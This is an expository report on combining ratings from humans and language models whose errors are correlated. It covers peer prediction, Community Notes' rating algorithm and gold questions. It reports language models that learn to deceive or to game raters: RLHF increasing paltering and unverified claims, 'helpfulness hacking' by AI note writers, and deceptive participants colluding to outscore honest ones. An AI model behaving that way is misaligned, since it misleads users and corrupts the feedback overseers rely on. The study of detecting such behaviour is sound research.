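Independence is a strong assumption for raters who read the same text. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that it requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that even people who decide separately tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways.

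Raters can agree for the wrong reason when an answer is fluent but false, and training on ratings may produce more such answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top evaluator rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On one of the benchmarks, RLHF also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) more common. One would expect this if a reward model is trained on ratings from people who share a weakness. Mistakes peculiar to one rater mostly cancel out across many raters, but when most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns to reward the answers they wrongly prefer.

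Raters on the same project also learn from the same guidelines and examples, so an error in the guidelines can become everyone's error. The clearest measurements of what common training can do come from language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine such judges were correlated, and found an average of 0.391 between pairs. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

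k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. For the nine judges, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns that a ratio like this applies only to the models and tasks in the test. It says even less about the size of the effect in people.

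Human raters can pick up the errors of language models by consulting them. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. Some raters do it to avoid mistakes. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in Artificial Intelligence") summarises interviews from New Scientist in which one worker said she began by having a chatbot check her work against the project's guidelines. If many raters do that, they will all miss whatever the chatbot misses.

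It is hard to say how common this is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and 14 of them said one sign was that different workers' answers were very similar. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. None of these figures measures AI use in preference comparisons, where it would be harder to spot because raters click an answer instead of writing one.

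An experiment gives better evidence of the effect on labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. Those people adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. They were no faster, but they felt more confident. Language models scored higher when evaluated against the resulting labels. Because the tasks were subjective, the experiment shows that a shared source of suggestions makes people's labels more alike, but not that it makes them wrong.

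Having raters consult different AI systems might not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula above, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

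Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. After ChatGPT launched, forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus moved no further towards the models' forecasts than the eventual outcomes could explain. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so raters paid by the task may behave differently.

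Raters can also agree because they coordinate or because they are the same person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work at companies such as Outlier and CrowdGen. Two accounts that agree on everything may therefore have one owner, and an account with a pharmacist's qualifications may no longer belong to the pharmacist. The existence of this market is not evidence that buyers coordinate their ratings. Sabotage could also make raters agree without coordination. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst output deliberately. Two people who did this independently would agree with each other and outvote an honest third rater.

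### The surprisingly popular answer

An expert in the minority often knows what the majority will get wrong. A pharmacist who reads a long, confident answer with the wrong dose can guess that most people will prefer it. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues introduced, uses this knowledge. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The developer then chooses the answer whose share of the votes exceeds the raters' average prediction.

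*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives an example of a yes/no question whose correct answer is "no". In it, 60% of voters answer "yes" and expect 90% of people to do the same. The other 40% answer "no" but still expect 60% of people to answer "yes". The average prediction is therefore 78% for "yes" (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%) and 22% for "no". Because "no" gets 40% of the votes, more than predicted, the method correctly chooses it.

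To see why the rule works, suppose everyone knows how the votes would split if yes were correct and how they would split if no were correct, but not everyone knows which is the case. Suppose also that yes gets more votes when it is correct than when it isn't. An unsure person will predict something between the two splits. If no is correct, the actual vote for yes is the lower of the two, so the average prediction for yes will be too high unless everyone is certain.

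The rule can also pick the pharmacist's answer in a group of three, if the pharmacist anticipates what the others will choose. Say the lawyer and the editor choose the long answer and predict that 90% of people will choose it too. The pharmacist chooses the short answer but predicts that 70% will choose the long one. The long answer's actual share is 67%, below the average prediction of 83%, so the rule picks the short answer. If the pharmacist had predicted 10% instead, the average would have been 63% and the rule would have picked the long answer. The method can therefore fail when a specialist doesn't realise how convincing a wrong answer is. With only three raters, it can also fail because of one careless prediction.

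The method also needs at least one rater who knows the correct answer. If every rater copies an answer from the same chatbot, their predictions contain no information that could correct it.

Predicting other raters' answers takes time, especially when raters have to rank several outputs. Four outputs can be ranked in 24 ways, and under the original method each rater would have to predict the share of raters who choose each ranking. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* therefore proposes simpler questions, such as which output most people will put first. When raters compare only two outputs, they need to predict only one percentage.

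A developer could estimate raters' competence by scoring them against the surprisingly popular answers instead of the majority's. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) presents a model that infers the correct answers and, when there are several questions, also estimates each person's expertise. The model assumes that each person receives some evidence about the true answer, and uses it both to answer the question and to predict other people's answers. It can select an answer that only a minority chose. It performed well against other statistical models on data from seven studies covering different kinds of expertise, but a developer would still need to test it on AI outputs.

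### How peer prediction turns predictability into a score

A puzzle about two circles shows why people who know more can often predict the answers of people who know less. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does it make? The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4 because following the curve adds one turn. Someone who answers 4 has probably noticed the obvious answer and can predict that others will give it, while someone who answers 3 has little reason to predict that others will say 4. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) asks people for their own answer and their guess at other people's answers, then counts how many people give each combination.

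In the slides for their paper *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen turn the same puzzle into a rule for comparing two people. If Alice correctly predicts Bob's answer and Bob does not predict Alice's, Alice ranks higher. On the painkiller question, the pharmacist would predict the lawyer's choice, while the lawyer would wrongly expect the pharmacist to agree. But if people are rewarded for being hard to predict, Alice can easily cheat by predicting Bob honestly and answering the question itself at random.

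Peer prediction avoids this by asking each participant only for an answer, and leaving the predictions to somebody else. The full paper, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), scores an answer as follows:

1. Choose one participant as the source and another as the target.
2. Ask a third party, the predictor, how probable the target's answer is.
3. Show the predictor the source's answer and ask again.
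4. Give the source the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. Repeat this for every pair of participants and every predictor, and add up the scores.

If A_s is the source's answer, A_t the target's and Pr_j the probability from predictor j, the total for participant s is

S_s = Σ_t Σ_j [log Pr_j(A_t | A_s) − log Pr_j(A_t)]

For example, if the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The predictor has its own score, which is highest when it reports its true probabilities. The paper calls the predictor an "expert", although it can be much weaker than the participants.

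If everyone is honest, a participant's average score equals the mutual information between their answer and the others' answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Distorting an answer cannot add information to it, so nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives a participant a higher expected payoff, if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related.

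The proof is about honesty, though, and the two novices honestly report a mistaken belief. If the novices and the expert submit only yes or no, and both labels are equally common, each novice has an expected score of about 0.51 and the expert has 0.04. The novices score higher because each one's label strongly predicts the other's. Peer prediction on bare labels therefore fails in the same way as the three-rater formula.

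Written reasons could change this. If the pharmacist explains that the long answer looks thorough but gives the wrong dose, the explanation helps a predictor guess what lay readers will choose, which a single click doesn't. Even with written reasons, a participant has no incentive to report something that nobody else knows, because it doesn't help to predict anyone. This is a serious gap for a project that employs one pharmacist. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group larger and more diverse, but say in the slides that they are not satisfied with this solution.

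### The test on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including medicine and law. Language models were both the participants and the predictors, and no human raters took part. The researchers used the known answers only to check the results.

In the training test, the researchers first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then ranked answers by their peer prediction scores and trained the model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades that a language model gave each answer directly recovered less, even when the grading model had 7 billion parameters.

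Another test compared honest and deceptive participants with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, using predictors with between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones better as the size gap between participant and predictor grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

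Qiu and colleagues explain why a weaker predictor does better by comparing it to a juror who hears an informant. A well-informed juror can work out most of the case alone, but a less informed one has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps that juror much more and a lie does much more harm. The study's largest participant, with 405 billion parameters, appeared in a separate test without deception, where larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

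These results concern deception, and a score that detects lies doesn't necessarily detect errors. The scores' correlation with answer correctness was 0.19 for a predictor with 500 million parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. For a direct judge with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that a correlation between a continuous score and a yes/no outcome tends to be low, but this doesn't explain why two of the correlations are negative.

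The scores also tracked accuracy more closely in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.33 elsewhere. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer who estimates competence by topic would have to check whether the scores track accuracy in each topic.

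Scores also depend on the choice of predictor. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with one predictor but on only 44% with another. Qiu and colleagues advise testing possible predictors on tasks with known answers, so peer prediction reduces the need for gold questions but doesn't remove it.

According to the paper, the assumption of common beliefs is the biggest obstacle to using the method in practice. A second theorem drops this assumption but requires a large pool of participants and predictors whose beliefs are representative of the same population. For example, suppose that seeing one person's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of 2.7, and that people's expectations never differ by more than the same factor. To guarantee with 95% confidence that nobody gains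 more than 0.1 points by lying on a yes/no question, the theorem requires about 1,300 participants and as many predictors. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Neither theorem covers collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones, but two deceptive participants scored above them. A 360-million-parameter predictor was more robust to deception, although its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. In a group of two novices and one expert, the less competent raters are the majority even though no one intends to deceive.

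### Finding the shared error

A fourth rater can expose the problem, provided that the new rater doesn't share the misconception. Suppose a second expert joins, and both experts are always right:

| | Novice 1 | Novice 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice 1 | – | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Novice 2 | 95% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Expert 1 | 60% | 60% | – | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 60% | 60% | 100% | – |

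The raters now form two clusters, with high agreement within each and low agreement between them. The three-rater formula also gives inconsistent estimates of the same rater's competence, depending on who else is in the group. Expert 1 gets 61% when grouped with the two novices, but 100% when grouped with novice 1 and expert 2. Novice 1 gets either 97% or 60%.

A developer can check any four raters for this. If their errors are independent, the rescaled agreement of raters 1 and 2 times that of raters 3 and 4 should equal the agreement of raters 1 and 3 times that of raters 2 and 4. Here the first product is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, and the second is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. With real data, the two products will differ somewhat by chance, so only a clear gap is a warning.

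Clusters show that the raters are not independent, but not which cluster is right. Clusters may also form because raters have different values, as political factions do, in which case neither side has made an error. For factual items, the quickest way to find out which cluster is right is to check some of the answers they disagree on. If the formula's first estimates were correct, the expert would be right on only about one in 900 of the answers where the expert alone dissented. If a few checks show that the expert was right, the developer can reject those estimates. Checking randomly chosen answers would take longer, because all three raters agree on more than half of them.

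Whoever settles the disputed answers must not share the misconception. The circle puzzle appeared in a 1982 SAT, the American college admission test, and the people who set it got the answer wrong. Everyone who answered 3 would have received full marks on a gold question with the same mistake.

Gold questions measure each rater's error rates, and some calculations then work even if the raters' errors are related. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows this for correcting one rater's labels on average. If a rater passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and passes 56% of a batch overall, the true share of correct answers is (0.56 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 60%, whatever the other raters did. The calculation only requires that the rater's error rates are the same on this batch as on the gold questions.

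*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case in which three AI judges vote on one item, and two of them share training data and prompts. A method that combines the votes as if the judges were independent chooses the wrong label, even though it has each judge's exact error rates, because it counts the two similar judges as separate evidence.

Raters who make the same errors can outweigh a more accurate rater. Suppose two labels are equally common, an expert is right 75% of the time, and two novices who always give the same label are right 65% of the time. When the expert disagrees with the novices, a calculation that treats all three as independent gives the expert a 47% chance of being right. Because the second novice's label adds no information, the novices should count as one vote, which raises the expert's chance to 62%. The developer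 therefore needs to know which raters make the same errors, as well as how often each rater is wrong.

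## Community Notes as a working system without ground truth

Two novices with the same misconception should count as about one vote. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, applies a similar idea to politics. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. AI systems now write some of the notes too. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Nobody has a set of correct verdicts to check against, so the algorithm has to assess both notes and raters from the ratings alone. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outside researchers can test the system.

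### How the rating model works

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. It is positive for someone who calls most notes helpful and negative for someone who rarely does.
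- i_n is the quality of the note, meaning the part of its ratings that the other terms don't explain.
- f_u·f_n is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. If both have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. If they have opposite signs, it goes down.

The algorithm looks for the numbers that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. Its basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

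The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from their ratings, without asking them to declare their politics. According to the forum explainer *Community Notes by X*, the resulting scale runs roughly from left to right. The scale may mean something else in countries where politics doesn't divide along one line, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compare it with measured political dimensions in 13 countries.

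To see why support from opposed raters counts, suppose three notes each get 12 ratings from people of average leniency, whose viewpoints are either +1 or −1. With μ at 0.17, as in the full dataset, and the penalties that Truong and colleagues report, the formula gives:

| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 side | "Helpful" ratings from the −1 side | Quality | Viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
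| 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.66 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 of 12 | Nobody rated it | 0.11 | 0.55 | No |
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |

Ten of 12 raters liked each of the top two notes, so a majority vote would treat them alike. But when all the ratings come from one side, high quality and a matching viewpoint explain them equally well, so the penalties determine how the algorithm divides the support between the two. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes five times as much of the support to viewpoint. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a majority vote could let a partisan bloc promote the notes it likes and suppress the rest.

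The method corrects for shared errors that follow the viewpoint scale, but not for errors that both sides make. If people on the left and the right have the same misconception about painkillers, a note that repeats it will get a high quality score.

### The rater helpfulness score

The algorithm also drops raters with poor records. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the project's documentation, gives the rater helpfulness score as

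(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings the person has made and s is the number that matched the note's final status, Helpful or Not Helpful. The number h counts notes that the person called helpful although other raters strongly tagged them as harassment or abuse.

A person with 24 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.80. If that person also rated one abusive note helpful, the score falls to (24 − 10)/30, or 0.47. The algorithm scores notes in two rounds, and the second includes only people who score at least 0.66 and have made at least ten ratings. The score only determines who is included, so someone at 0.95 has no more influence than someone at 0.70.

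A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a status. Without this rule, people could raise their scores by rating old notes to match their known status.

The score measures agreement with an outcome that the raters themselves produced. When a pharmacist rejects a polished but false medical note, that rating counts against the pharmacist if the note reaches Helpful status. If this happens on 11 of 30 valid ratings, the pharmacist scores 0.63 even if the other 19 all match the outcome, and the algorithm drops the pharmacist's ratings on every subject.

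Notes that never reach a final status don't affect the score. Truong and colleagues cite research finding that only 8.3% of submitted notes had reached Helpful status by January 2025. The score is therefore based on notes on which raters reached a consensus, and may be a poor measure of how someone handles contested ones.

Raters who also write notes must pass two more tests, both based on how others rated their notes. This assumes that good writers are good raters, which the conference data from Zahorodnii and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

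### What the topic models estimate

In March 2024, X added separate models for some topics. A classifier that starts from a list of typical words assigns notes to topics, and each note goes to at most one topic model. Each topic model fits the same formula to the ratings of notes on its topic. It can therefore estimate a strong viewpoint on that topic for a rater who is near the middle of the general scale.

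A topic model can stop a note from reaching Helpful status if it estimates the note's quality to be below 0.25 or its viewpoint to be outside −0.5 to 0.5. It can do this only when at least five raters on each side of the topic's own scale have rated the note.

These models estimate a rater's leniency and viewpoint within the topic, not their knowledge of it. The formula has no term for how well a person recognises quality, because i_n has the same effect on everyone's predicted rating. A pharmacist and a copy editor with the same viewpoint on health have the same influence on a health note. DOCS, by contrast, gives each worker a separate accuracy for each domain.

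The code comes close to a competence score in one place. A topic model seems to calculate each rater's rate of agreement with final outcomes, because that rate is among the figures it discards at the end. But this would still be agreement with other raters on the topic, and the topic models pass no rater scores on to the rest of the system.

### Adding a sensitivity for each rater

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add the missing term. Their model, QS-MF, gives each rater a quality sensitivity ρ_u, which is never negative:

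r_un = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

The standard model is the special case in which ρ_u is 1 for everyone. When ρ_u is 0, a person's ratings depend only on leniency, viewpoint and chance.

To estimate ρ_u, the algorithm subtracts the average, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint product from each rating. If d_un is what remains, the sensitivity is

ρ_u = (Σ d_un·i_n + λ) / (Σ i_n² + λ)

or zero if this comes out negative. Both sums run over the notes that the person has rated. The constant λ pulls the estimate towards 1, in the same way as shrinkage towards an average. In the study it works out at about 2.2.

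For example, suppose every note has a quality of 0.2 or −0.2, and what remains of a rater's ratings has no relation to quality. After ten ratings, the rater's sensitivity is 2.2/(0.4 + 2.2), or about 0.85. It falls to 0.35 after 100 ratings and 0.05 after 1,000. A newcomer therefore starts with normal influence and loses it only as evidence builds up. After estimating sensitivities, the algorithm recalculates each note's quality, giving more weight to raters with high sensitivity, and repeats both steps.

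Goyal and colleagues also considered weighting raters by how predictable they are, much as the conference study weighted reviewers by 1/σ². On Community Notes this would favour the wrong raters, because a strict partisan is easy to predict from viewpoint and someone who calls everything helpful is easy to predict from leniency. In the data, these weights rose sharply with the strength of a rater's viewpoint but had almost no correlation with quality sensitivity (−0.075).

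#### Is the sensitivity a stable trait?

The study used all the ratings of political notes in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, after removing raters and notes with ten ratings or fewer. This left 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes by 412,000 people. Goyal and colleagues randomly split each person's ratings into two halves and calculated a simple version of the sensitivity in each:

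| Ratings per person | People | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| 20–50 | 137,551 | 0.33 |
| 50–100 | 76,434 | 0.50 |
| 100–200 | 49,024 | 0.64 |
| 200–500 | 32,387 | 0.78 |
| 500 or more | 14,935 | 0.89 |

The correlation over everyone was 0.41 and barely changed (0.39) after an adjustment for viewpoint, so people do seem to differ in a lasting way. However, both halves used note qualities from a single fit to all the ratings, which may have raised the correlation somewhat. Without known answers, a split-half test also can't show that the difference is one of competence.

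The table also shows how much data such an estimate needs. People with 50 to 100 ratings have roughly 35 in each half, so a correlation of 0.5 implies a shrinkage weight of about 35 ratings. A developer who wanted a separate sensitivity for each topic might need about that many ratings per topic before a rater's own record counted for more than the average.

#### What "the same accuracy" means

Goyal and colleagues then asked how many ratings the model needs to score a new note. They took notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, estimated quality from a random sample of each note's ratings, and compared the result with a later estimate. QS-MF matched the standard model's error at 20 ratings with 27% fewer ratings. The reduction was 26% at 40 ratings, 30% at 80 and 40% at 160.

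The later estimate came from the same model, retrained after most of the ratings had been collected. Nobody knew the true quality of the notes, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that later estimate. A model that gave every note the same score would be perfectly accurate by this test after a single rating. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect a model that converges quickly to a wrong answer.

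The size of the saving is also hard to explain. According to the paper's formula, equal weights multiply the variance of a quality estimate by 1 + v/m², where v and m are the variance and mean of the sensitivities. Since 80% of the fitted sensitivities are between 0.79 and 1.21, this factor is roughly 1.03, which means a saving of about 3%. The true sensitivities may vary more than the fitted ones, but most of the reported saving probably has some other cause. QS-MF's estimates may simply be more consistent with one another. In a separate test, QS-MF reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by only 2.6%.

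Goyal and colleagues compared QS-MF with the rating model alone and do not describe using the helpfulness filter. If they left the filter out, the live system might gain less from QS-MF, because the filter already removes some of the worst raters.

#### The test with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, the researchers generated artificial ratings for the same pairs of people and notes. Good raters had a sensitivity of 1, while bad raters had a sensitivity of 0 and voted by viewpoint, voted at random or always gave the same rating. Estimated sensitivity separated good raters from bad ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.949 when 10% of raters were bad and 0.967 when 50% were. With half the raters bad, the error in estimated note quality was 0.204, compared with 0.324 under the standard model.

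This shows that the method can find raters who ignore quality when the data follow its assumptions. None of the artificial raters shared a sincere mistake about quality. If enough raters did, the estimated quality would move towards their opinion, and they would appear sensitive to quality.

Goyal and colleagues discuss an expert who notices a flaw that most people miss. They expect the expert to receive a high sensitivity once the correct information spreads through the network and later ratings confirm the expert's view. This is plausible for a news story that reporters keep investigating. But a pharmacist who rejects an AI answer with the wrong dose can't rely on later ratings for confirmation, because later raters will see the same polished answer and probably nothing else.

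### Suppressed notes and manipulation

Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew the true quality of every note. In a small simulation where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the notes it should have published.

They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as unevenly spread as on X. Even with honest raters, over 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished in most conditions, and 30–40% in the most favourable one. This share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. The larger simulation probably went so much worse because its ratings were sparse, although its notes also varied more in quality.

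The researchers also added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but marked down the helpful ones. When these made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Below that level, the helpfulness filter removed most of the bad raters. Above it, they changed so many outcomes that their ratings matched the outcomes and they passed the filter. Any score that rewards agreement with the result has this weakness, since a large enough group can change the result.

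A coordinated group that targeted only notes with one viewpoint had to make up about 20% of the raters to suppress all of those notes. In some of the simulations with polarised or selective honest raters, 5% was nearly enough. Notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected, so someone who looked only at the total output could miss the attack.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes one such attempt, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had reached Helpful status in about three hours, and lost it about a day later. The timing suggests that the subscribers caused the change, but doesn't prove it. New accounts could make such campaigns more effective. Goyal and colleagues point out that the algorithm gives newcomers a viewpoint near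 zero, so they look like the neutral raters whose ratings count most.

QS-MF might help, but its tests don't settle whether it does. When Goyal and colleagues corrupted the ratings of up to 100,000 people, the attackers' average sensitivity stayed well below that of honest raters. But those attackers voted by viewpoint, at random or always "helpful", which is easier to detect than the selective dishonesty in the simulations of Truong and colleagues. In a test closer to those simulations, people with real rating histories attacked good notes from the other side, and QS-MF reduced the damage to the notes' scores by only 8% to 39%.

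The exact thresholds of 12% and 20% may not hold on X. Truong and colleagues built their simulations on the algorithm's own assumptions, with a single viewpoint scale. The simulated bad raters could also always tell which notes were helpful, while real saboteurs would sometimes get this wrong.

### Training AI on the community's ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose that AI systems write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. Three members of the team work on Community Notes at X. They also suggest using the ratings to train the AI writers, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF):

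1. Train a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note.
2. Use the predicted ratings to calculate the note's expected quality, i_n.
3. Train the writer to produce notes with a higher expected quality.

Under the proposal, a note that one side likes and the other dislikes would earn a low reward, which standard RLHF doesn't ensure. The proposal included no experiment.

Li and colleagues warn that writers could learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are false. RLCF would make this worse if raters on both sides believed the same false notes, because those notes would earn a high reward. Writers might also converge on one bland, inoffensive style, so Li and colleagues suggest an extra reward for new approaches. To help raters check claims, they propose having one AI system attack a note and another defend it. This could catch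 errors, but if all raters read the same debate, their mistakes would become more correlated.

X let outside developers submit AI-written notes from June 2025. In February 2026 it added collaborative notes, which its language model Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May and compared them with other notes from the same period:

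| Type of note | Reached Helpful status | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Written by people | 9.0% | 23 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

De and colleagues also cite early evidence from Li and Bakker (2026) that AI writers can outperform the average human writer. Both comparisons use raters' responses to the notes, and nobody checked whether the notes were correct. If AI systems are better at sounding neutral, their notes could reach Helpful status more often without being more accurate. AI and human writers may also have chosen different posts to write about.

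Collaborative notes probably did poorly largely because they had too few raters. The median number of raters was five, the minimum for a note to receive a score. Each revision counts as a new note and starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the original version also rated the second. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% of them had no other notes.

Revision improved the notes' scores. In the 285 revisions that De and colleagues could analyse in detail, suggestions that challenged the main claim preceded larger gains. Suggestions with a link or another checkable claim did no better than the rest. This is a little worrying for a fact-checking system, because evidence should improve a note. But the sample is small, and a higher score means only that more people from both sides found the note helpful.

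Suggestions from people who had rated many notes were also followed by larger gains, and suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints by smaller ones. This is some evidence that a person's history predicts how useful their feedback will be, but it doesn't show that the person knows the subject, because the analysis didn't relate suggestions to each person's record on the topic.

### What carries over to other AI outputs

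The rating model adapts easily to preference comparisons. If one rater scores answers A and B, the average and the rater's leniency affect both scores equally and cancel out. With the sensitivity included, the expected difference is

ρ_u·(i_A − i_B) + f_u·(f_A − f_B)

A developer could put this expression into the Boltzmann formula, where ρ_u would replace β. The second term would account for differences in values, which Freedman and colleagues' model treats as errors. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and a careful rater has a sensitivity of 2, but B fits the rater's values better, so the second term is −1. The total is 1, so the rater picks A 73% of the time. A model without the second term would estimate β as 1, half the rater's true sensitivity. None of the studies above tested this on preference comparisons.

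The rule about valid ratings is also worth copying. A developer who scores raters against a consensus should count only the labels that raters gave before they could see the consensus.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Goyal and colleagues had an average of 123 ratings per note and 109 per person. A developer who collects five labels per output has about 4% as many ratings per item, and simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that many good outputs would then go unrecognised. But a developer can assign raters to outputs, whereas volunteers on X choose which notes to rate. In the simulations with honest raters, errors were less common when people rated more notes from the opposite side.

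For questions of fact, requiring support from both sides may not identify the right answer even when the algorithm finds the relevant division. On medical outputs, the main division might be between pharmacists and lay readers. Suppose six pharmacists and six lay readers judge the two painkiller answers from the start of this report. All the pharmacists call the short, correct answer helpful and reject the long, wrong one, and all the lay readers do the opposite. As in the last row of the first table, both answers get a quality of 0.33, and neither is published. This is acceptable for a fact-checking program, which can leave a post without a note. But a reward model has to learn which answer is better, and here it would receive the same score for both.

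## Testing raters on questions with known answers

In the last example, six pharmacists disagreed with six lay readers about the painkiller, and their ratings alone couldn't show which group was right. A developer can find out by having a specialist settle the answer before raters see the question. Questions like this, called gold questions, measure accuracy without assuming anything about how raters' errors are related. But someone has to settle every answer, and raters spend time on items that produce no new labels.

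### Entry tests, hidden questions and visible questions

Gold questions can appear in an entry test or during the work. Hidden gold questions look like ordinary items, so raters don't know which items are tests. With visible gold questions, raters see the correct answer after they respond, so they also learn from the test.

In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016), contributors first had to pass a quiz. Each task after that contained four ordinary images of stained tissue and one hidden test image, and contributors could continue only while their accuracy on the test images stayed above 60%. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions, set the threshold at 70%.

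Short tests often misclassify raters. On ten yes/no questions with a pass mark of 70%, someone who guesses has a 17% chance of passing, and a rater with a true accuracy of 80% has a 12% chance of failing. With 20 questions, these chances drop to 6% and 9%. Even on a long test, a good pharmacist will usually fail if most of the questions are about law, so an entry test for specialists needs a separate score for each topic.

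Hidden questions also catch raters who pass the entry test and then stop trying, but they use up gold questions quickly. The platform in the *SemStyle* study, CrowdFlower, never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so the supply of gold questions limited how much each worker could do. With one gold question for every four ordinary outputs, a rater who judges 400 ordinary outputs needs 100 different gold questions.

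*SemStyle* used a few clear examples labelled by hand. To get more, it added questions on which all three annotators had agreed, as CrowdFlower's documentation recommended. This takes almost no extra work, but it treats the group's opinion as the correct answer. On the earlier batch of polished medical answers, the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, the lawyer 30% and the editor 20%. All three are right on 5.4% of the answers and all three are wrong on 5.6%, so about half of the unanimous answers would enter the gold set with the wrong label.

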